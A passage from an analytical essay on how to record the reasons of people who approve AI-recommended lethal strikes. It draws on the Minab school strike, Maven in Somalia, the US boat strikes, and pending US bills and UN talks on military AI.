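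If the account is accurate, the commander chose to override a warning he had seen. In that respect he did worse than rubber-stamp the target, but his choice also helps investigators, because they can ask him what risk he thought he was taking. His answer would matter a great deal to a court that accepted recklessness as enough for guilt. But expediency explains only why he didn't wait for better intelligence. It gave him no reason to believe the building was a naval facility, and he would still have depended on the database for that.

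It also matters whether the commander dismissed a warning about this particular building or waived the age limit for several hundred targets with a single instruction. Cohen's sources don't make clear which happened.

### Did software choose the school?

According to Military Times, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon appears to have published no answer to either question. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A human could have made the final decision to strike in Minab even if nobody verified the target.

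In March, officials told The New York Times that they thought the mistake was an ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who agreed. Bloomberg's September account, based on more than two dozen current and former officials, gave AI a larger role. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's report that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

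No published finding shows an AI error at Minab, such as software selecting the school, misreading an image of it or producing a false answer. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding to attack a school. The reported failure is that people relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was never meant to perform. After the attack, Palantir built tools to review old intelligence and flag inconsistencies.

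This kind of mistake predates the software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. At Minab, some staff apparently made a similar assumption about a program. After the 1999 bombing, however, investigators could ask the CIA's analysts what they had checked.

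Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried existing bad intelligence into operational decisions with unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible but difficult to test. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had already shortened the time for finalising targets. Rushed staff using older software might have approved the same entry, or they might have prepared fewer targets and never reached the school. To separate the effect of AI from that of time pressure, investigators would need to know when the site was added to the target list, and by whom or what.

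Outside bodies have reached legal conclusions that do not depend on who approved a strike or what that person believed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission went further in a non-binding report, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. A prosecutor charging an individual, however, would have to prove both who approved the strike and what that person believed.

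### An inquiry without a published report

Within a week of the Minab strike, by Cohen's account, American military staff had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. An unnamed general from outside Central Command then led a separate investigation, whose staff interviewed service members involved in the strike. He submitted a version of the report to Central Command in April.

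The process then stalled. Three sources told Cohen that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They also said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers read them. A US official disputed the first criticism, saying that the general's investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. Keeping interviews confidential can protect witnesses, but commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used the information to avoid repeating the mistake.

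The senators asked for the complete report by 20 July, along with a public version and a plan to prevent another such strike. President Trump told Fox News that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, Bloomberg's sources said that the report had been nearly complete for months, but that Pentagon officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was still under way. As of December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report, and Congress is considering legislation to force its release.

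The military finished another inquiry from the same weekend, into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the Army produced a report of nearly 400 pages and briefed at least three of the families in mid-November, one of them for about three hours. That report isn't public either, and it frustrated several relatives. But they could question an officer in person, an opportunity the parents in Minab appear not to have had.

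### Somalia, before and after Maven

The Airwars analysis of Somalia looks beyond a single strike like Minab and tries to find the effect of AI across many. Shabibi (2026) presents it in The Intercept, in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The analysis relies on the date when the military introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, which was December 2017 according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and sees no evidence for the claim that AI made targeting more accurate.

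The main limit is that the number of strikes Maven assisted is still classified, so researchers can compare the years before and after its arrival but not strikes that used it with strikes that did not. Other things changed in Somalia at about the same time. The first Trump administration loosened the rules of engagement in 2017, and the number of strikes the US military announced rose from 35 that year to 63 in 2019. Even if each strike had remained as dangerous to civilians as before, deaths would have risen by about 80 per cent. Death counts are also uncertain because al-Shabaab, the armed group the United States is fighting there, often forces the phone network to shut down.

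The analysis is therefore reasonable evidence against the claim that Maven made the strikes in Somalia safer for civilians. It is much weaker evidence that Maven made them more dangerous, although the headline suggests this, and it can't link the software to any particular death.

Reporting has linked one deadly strike in Syria to a detection by Maven. In October 2019, three farm workers were driving home near the site of the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi, drawing on Manson, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

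The public learned of Maven's part only in 2026, so for seven years nobody outside the military knew to ask about it. The detection also explains only how the commander learned of the van. Someone still had to decide that the people inside were a threat, and Barakat would want that decision explained.

An earlier strike in Somalia left far better records. On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven reached the country, an American drone killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam in a pickup truck. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven analysed the footage. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes the military's inquiry, which the news site obtained through a freedom of information request. Task force members had watched the truck live and logged each "adult male" who got in or out. They mistook the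 woman and child for a man. Luul's brother, driving the other way, had recognised her through the window with Mariam on her lap.

The inquiry was able to examine the reasons for the strike. It found that the task force had followed standard procedures, and it held nobody responsible. Seven relatives told The Intercept that they had never received compensation or an apology.

Inquiries can also end much earlier. US Africa Command reviewed reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, in November 2025. It concluded that the evidence did not show US forces were more likely than not responsible, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. Some evidence supports its caution. The command confirmed strikes on 14 and 15 November, whereas a UN-led monitoring network recorded 12 civilian deaths between the 16th and the 18th,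 when there was also fighting on the ground. But the command did not say whether it had interviewed the wounded, the relatives or the hospital staff, so it is unclear whether the evidence was missing or the reviewers had not looked for it.

### Fewer people to investigate

Any of these inquiries needs staff. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm, which included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to analyse incidents and train personnel. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run the centre. In May 2026 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a review of how the plan was working. Military Times summarises three of the problems it found:

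- the Pentagon had lost or reassigned personnel who worked on civilian harm
- it had stopped funding a platform for managing data on civilian harm
- the senior committee that was supposed to steer the work had stopped meeting

The loss of the data platform may be the most damaging for investigations into software. An investigator can learn little from one mistaken strike about whether a system has a recurring fault. To find a pattern, someone has to record many incidents in the same form and note which system was involved in each. The Pentagon doesn't have to identify the system in its annual reports on civilian casualties. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told a congressional hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians.

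At the same hearing, Steven Feldstein, one of O'Connor's sources on the Iran campaign, asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. If a basic review took one analyst one working day, reviewing the 13,000 targets reportedly struck in the first month would take 59 analysts a year. An army that uses software to attack more targets needs more investigators to keep the same standard of inquiry, but the inspector general found that staff were leaving.

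Officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed the cuts in civilian-protection staff among the causes of the Minab strike. The cuts may therefore have made the mistake more likely and also left fewer people to explain it.

### The drug boats

Some killings go unexplained for reasons other than a lack of staff or missing records. Since September 2025 the United States has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. By the end of that year it had announced more than 30 strikes, which killed more than 100 people. The people who ordered the attacks have said that they did, and there is no good public evidence that a decision-support system recommended any of the boats as targets.

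The first strike, on 2 September, killed 11 people. Two men were still alive in the wreckage after the initial missile, and US forces killed them in a second attack. The White House confirmed in December that Hegseth had authorised the operation and that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the second attack.

The duty to investigate depends on which law applies. In October 2025 the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would let it treat the crews as enemy fighters. It would then have to investigate only suspected violations, and it denies that there have been any. Many legal experts reject the claim of armed conflict because smuggling drugs is not an armed attack and the cartels are not engaged in sustained fighting with American forces. They think human rights law governs the strikes, as it governs the police in the station case,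 in which case the state has to investigate every death. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took this position and called for prompt and independent investigations.

The evidence for such an investigation is unusually good. The military has video of the strikes, and Bradley, a named officer, explained his decision to members of Congress in a closed briefing that December. He reportedly said that the wreck might still hold cocaine that the survivors or other traffickers could recover. Lawmakers checked his account against the footage and reached different conclusions. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, thought the two men were trying to right the boat and continue. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, saw shipwrecked men in distress with no means of moving. Bradley's reason can be examined in a way that B.'s approvals could not.

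Investigators would find less information about the individuals on board. After an earlier briefing, Representative Sara Jacobs said Pentagon officials had told her they did not need to identify the people on a boat before attacking it. A reason for attacking a boat and its cargo is not a reason for killing a particular passenger, and the lack of such a reason here can be explained without a machine's involvement.

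Even when a killing can be investigated, someone with the power to obtain the evidence must do so and follow it. The military investigated the al-Qaim strike but could not say, at least publicly, whether software had helped choose the target. It also investigated the Minab strike but has not shared its findings. The second attack on the boat was easier to investigate than either, but Hegseth refused to release the full video to the public, and the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee soon said he was satisfied with what he had heard.

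An approver who has good reasons for a strike makes a killing easier to investigate, but cannot open an inquiry. Some families of those killed have tried to start one. Relatives of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian who died in a strike in September 2025, complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that December. The following month, the families of two Trinidadian men sued the US government in federal court, where a judge could order the government to produce evidence if the case proceeds far enough.

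## Which rules and records would preserve the reasons for an approval?

If a judge orders the US government to produce its evidence about a strike, the relatives' lawyers can receive only what somebody recorded. Very few rules specify what an approver must record. Most current and proposed rules ensure only that someone is responsible for an attack or could testify about it. Some new proposals would also require records, but mainly of what the machine did.

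### Rules that supply a name

In May and June 2026, after the first months of the war with Iran, several US senators introduced bills on military AI. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon to identify a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target.

Schiff's bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon system. Read literally, this definition could make the head of Central Command answerable for every strike in the Iran campaign. This would at least stop the military from blaming only the most junior person involved, but a general can say very little about one house among 1,000 targets.

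The designated commander must also exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". If he had to approve every target himself, he would have about 86 seconds for each on a day like the first day of the Iran campaign. The phrase "class of engagements" suggests that he could comply more easily by taking responsibility for a general rule, such as attacking everyone above a certain score. Investigators could then ask him to defend the rule, but he would have no reason specific to the person who died.

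Section 1653 of the Senate's draft National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets Pentagon policy each year, has a similar aim. According to Just Security, it would direct the Defense Secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. The strike on the school in Minab presumably also had a chain of command, but the public still doesn't know who approved it.

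### Rules that keep a witness

The main American rule in force is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government called it a flexible term because the right amount of judgment differs from one weapon to another. That flexibility makes sense for a ship's missile defences, which may have to fire before anyone could approve each shot, but it gives investigators no standard for deciding whether 20 seconds was too short. The rule also concerns what the system's design allows, and a system can allow careful judgment while the approver's orders discourage it.

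The directive was written for weapons, and a program that only recommends targets does not clearly count as one. Section 1524 of the House's defence bill would fill this gap. According to Just Security, it would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The new version would have to address traceability and auditing, but the Pentagon would decide what that involves.

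Section 1647 of the Senate's bill covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", an idea the committee took from Senator Mark Kelly, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). This means they can supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, understand the operational context, and ensure that the system is used lawfully. The bill would also have the military train staff to question and override the software.

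Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would essentially ban applying lethal force with AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", repeating a phrase that the directive leaves undefined. But Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

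An approver could satisfy the definition of ultimate human responsibility without assessing anyone, because the definition concerns what she can do. She would still make a better witness than an untrained approver, because she would know what the system's outputs meant and how to stop an attack.

Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability or its interface without fear of reprisal. An officer could use this to report that her screen hides conflicting evidence. It's less clear that the bill would protect her if she complained about being told to approve a target every 20 seconds, because that complaint is about her orders rather than the system.

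Kelly's bill would also create a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. The Pentagon would have to report cases in which AI selected a target inconsistent with the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. The repository would therefore include approvers' correct refusals, and analysts could begin to estimate how many errors approvers catch. Section 1647 also includes a repository of AI failures. However, the Pentagon might never record a strike like Minab if it accepted Palantir's position that the software was not at fault.

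### Records of the machine's reasons

The Schiff and Kelly bills, in almost the same words, would have the military keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a review after an attack. This would be a large improvement on the record of the al-Qaim strike, where Central Command could not say whether AI had helped choose the target. In the station case, investigators could use such records to find the misread number plate, the 91 per cent match and the officer's click.

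They might still find nothing about why she clicked. "Decision logic" appears to mean the machine's logic, since elsewhere in Kelly's bill the phrase describes information that a system gives its operators. "Human operator actions" would cover opening a file or approving a target. A police force or army could keep complete records of both without recording the approver's reasons.

Schiff's bill comes closer to requiring those grounds, because commanders and operators would have to "analyze the output" in accordance with the laws of war. A reviewer could reasonably argue that nobody can check compliance unless the approver records her analysis, but the Pentagon could just as easily decide that a log of clicks is enough.

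The two bills also have different gaps. Kelly's record-keeping requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and a contractor could claim that it is impracticable to record how a large neural network reached its result. Schiff's has no such qualification, but it covers only weapon systems. His definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that propose targets to their operators, but only if they also engage those targets. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the bill doesn't apply to a system like Lavender, which lists targets but doesn't engage them.

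U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. According to Just Security, it would also send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for further review. That review might catch a 55 per cent match, but the electrician scored 91 and would have looked like one of the clearer cases. An audit could recover the approver's reasons only if the documentation included them. Just Security finds that the bills in general give little guidance on what the military must keep to reconstruct a decision or explain it to the civilians it harmed.

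### What Congress and the Geneva talks have decided

None of this was law in early December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. An attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier. Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a joint version on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Days later, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the final text could appear that week.

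The negotiators do not appear to have published their text yet, so it is uncertain whether it includes sections 1647, 1653 and 1524. For investigations, the most important provision would be a duty to keep a record of each targeting decision. Just Security's account of section 1647 mentions the repository of failures but no such duty.

International rules are further off and may not cover decision-support systems. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that, before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be binding.

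The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

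The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the conference's result. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Critics, including Human Rights Watch, accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road".

Even the ban that the Red Cross wants would not cover Lavender or Maven as the two armies describe them, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and both armies say that a person decides. A ban could encourage rubber-stamping, because a state could exempt a weapon by adding someone to click "approve". Negotiators could prevent this by counting an approval as human intervention only if the approver made an assessment that could have led to refusal, and by requiring states to keep evidence of that assessment.

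Earlier drafts from the expert talks called for measures to reduce automation bias among operators. A state might comply by running a training course, which might make approvers more careful. But investigators would learn from the course only what an approver had been taught, not what she thought about a particular target.

### A record of one approval

A record of the duty officer's reasons could be fairly short. The table shows what she might have recorded in the station case if she had assessed the electrician, and one way each field could fail.

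| Field | Entry for the electrician | How the field could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's assessment before the software's recommendation appears | "Possibly the suspect" | She knows that the software has flagged him |
| What the system showed, and its stated confidence | Copy of the screen, with a 91 per cent match and a recommendation to shoot; program version and input data | The score may conceal conflicting evidence |
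| Sources the approver opened | Two camera stills and the suspect's photograph, but not the number-plate image | She may have opened a picture without studying it |
| Grounds, in the approver's words | "Face similar. Rucksack looks like the one in his video." | She may use a stock phrase, or let software write the entry |
| Doubts, from anyone involved | Camera operator: "Ears look different" | People may keep doubts to themselves |
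| Time taken | 70 seconds | Taking longer may cost lives, and the clock also runs while she is on the phone |
| Threshold in force, and who set it | 90; the name of the senior officer who chose it, and the tests he relied on | The police may keep the figure secret |

The computer could fill in four of the seven fields automatically: what it showed, which sources the approver opened, how long she took, and the threshold. People would have to enter her first assessment, her grounds and any doubts.

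With this record, investigators could look at the same two stills and judge whether the face was similar. They would know that she approved the shot despite a colleague's doubt about the ears, and that she never opened the image with the misread number plate. If she later followed her lawyer's advice and refused to testify, they would still have her reasons, because she would have recorded them before anyone died.

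A form can't record a reason the approver never had. If B. had filled it in honestly, he might have given his grounds as "male voice, instructed to check nothing else". That entry would still have helped an inquiry by pointing investigators to whoever gave the instruction.

### Assessing the target before seeing the recommendation

The approver would fill in the first field before the software showed her its score or recommendation. She would look at the photographs and other evidence and record whether she thought the person was the target, thought the person was not, or could not tell.

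There is some evidence that it matters whether reviewers form their own judgment before or after seeing a machine's recommendation. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to about 45 per cent. The study had no group that judged the images before seeing the suggestion, so it can't show how much that would have helped.

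Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested this more directly in 2021, though with members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People also liked these designs less, and busy officers might well look for ways around such a step.

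An approver's first assessment can't be fully independent if the software sends her only files on people it has flagged. The army could mix in files on people the software did not flag, much as a tester plants false recommendations, so that she could no longer assume everyone on her screen was a suspect. This would add work, and the army would need safeguards against attacking any of the added people.

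The field would also show how often approvers change their minds. Suppose an officer's first assessment differs from the software's in 100 cases, and she switches to its answer in 95 of them. Investigators would know that the final decision in those 95 cases came mostly from the machine. She may have been right to switch, because the software may be more accurate than she is.

A record can't supply a human reason for an approval if a person cannot assess the evidence at all. Some of the traits that reportedly raised a Lavender score, such as frequent changes of phone, would mean little to an analyst on their own. An honest officer might enter "cannot tell" for many targets. The army would then have to reject most of the list or openly accept that it was attacking people solely on the software's recommendation, and the record would show which it chose.

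### Stock phrases and drafts by software

Anyone who has to explain thousands of similar decisions will start to repeat phrases, as the Zagreb judge did in his surveillance orders. After each street stop, New York police officers ticked boxes on a form to explain their suspicion, and their answers were repetitive too. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge considered data on 4.4 million stops between 2004 and 2012. Officers had ticked "furtive movements" on 42 per cent of the forms. The share of forms that named no specific suspected crime rose from 1 per cent in 2004 to 36 per cent in 2009.

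The judge still relied partly on the forms when she ruled that the police had stopped people unconstitutionally. But they were much less useful for explaining any one stop, since "furtive movements" could describe almost anybody. Boilerplate can therefore help expose a bad practice even when it can't be used to explain to a family why their relative was killed.

Investigators could test whether an approver's explanations are specific by taking ten of them and asking an outsider to match them to the ten target files. The outsider should match most of them if they are specific, but only about one on average if they are interchangeable, however many files there are. An army could run this test every month and return vague explanations to the officers who wrote them. An officer could still copy a detail from the file without thinking about it, but her first assessment and the list of sources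 she opened would make this easier to notice.

Software could also write the explanation, probably more convincingly than a tired officer. American police already use Axon's Draft One, which drafts reports from body-camera audio. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that the program did not keep its original draft, so nobody could later tell which words came from the officer. California passed a law that year requiring police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report.

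Armies could do the same, or forbid software from drafting this field and have approvers record their reasons by voice. Under either rule, an approver who has read only an AI-written summary of the intelligence may give reasons in her own words that still depend entirely on the machine's facts. The record should identify at least one original source that supports her reasons, such as an image or an intercepted call. If she has no access to any original source, this problem can't be solved.

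### Doubts that people would rather not record

An approver who records a doubt and then approves the target may be creating evidence against herself. If a court accepted recklessness as enough for guilt, the entry would help to convict her, so she would be safer leaving the field blank.

Other people should therefore be able to add doubts to the same file, with protection against reprisals similar to the protection in Kelly's bill. Somebody had doubts before the deaths at Stockwell and, reportedly, before those at Minab. A shared field in the file would have given those doubts a better chance of reaching the person who decided.

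A rule could also require the approver to enter "none" if she had no doubts, since a false statement is riskier for her than a blank. This would help, but investigators could never be sure that the record included all her doubts, because she could keep some to herself.

### Delay

Commanders will object that filling in forms takes time, and that a target may escape or an attacker may reach his victims during the delay. The total work is manageable. If the record added four minutes per target, 1,000 targets in a day would need about 67 more hours of work, which three additional officers on duty at all times could do. All 37,000 people whom Lavender marked would need about 2,470 hours, or about eight hours for each of the roughly 300 soldiers in the target centre that Dwoskin describes.

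Analysts would spend much of that time making the assessment rather than writing it down. The IDF says an analyst already examines every target independently. An army that claims this can count only the minute or so the analyst needs to note the result as time added by the record.

An army that has skipped the assessment until now would lose some lawful attacks by requiring it. The careful approver in the earlier example stopped 50 mistaken attacks per 1,000 recommendations, but also turned down 45 correct targets. If the delay let another 20 real militants escape, the army would give up 65 lawful attacks to avoid 50 mistaken ones. Whether that is worth it depends on what those militants would have done and on who else was in the 50 houses. No army has published the figures needed to compare these effects for a real system.

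Some approvals can't wait four minutes. If the man walking towards the station had been the bomber, the bomb might have exploded before the duty officer finished a careful form. She could instead give her reason aloud on a recorded line as she clicked, in five seconds or less, and complete the rest of the form within the hour. The system should mark the later entries as later, because they may contain reasons she thought of only afterwards.

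Officers could abuse this exception for urgent targets by calling every target urgent. An inspector could count how often they used it, and would have good reason to question its use if most of the targets labelled urgent were men asleep at home. In a real emergency, though, investigators may have to accept a few spoken words as the approver's full reasons.

### Secrecy

A complete record doesn't help relatives who never see it, and neither Kelly's bill nor the part of Schiff's that deals with targeting records gives them access. The incident repository in Kelly's bill would follow the usual classification rules, and the congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon would receive classified briefings on it twice a year.

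Some of the secrecy has a good purpose, such as hiding the threshold from the enemy or protecting an informant's life. But an army can protect this information without keeping sole control of the record. Within a day of the attack, it could send a sealed copy of each entry to an inspector outside the chain of command. The inspector could then check the reasons, and nobody could rewrite them to look better after bad publicity without being noticed.

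The state could also give relatives a shorter version. It could tell the electrician's sister that an officer had compared two camera images with the suspect's photograph, thought the face and rucksack matched, and gone ahead despite a colleague's doubts about the ears. None of this would reveal the threshold or how the software works.

Whether she receives even that much depends on the law and on the authorities' willingness to follow it. She lives in the country whose police killed her brother, so she can go to its courts and probably to its newspapers. A family bombed by a foreign army often has no court that will hear the case, and the army may not confirm that it carried out the strike. Such families would need a legal right to the reasons and a court or inspector with the power to enforce it, which better records cannot provide.
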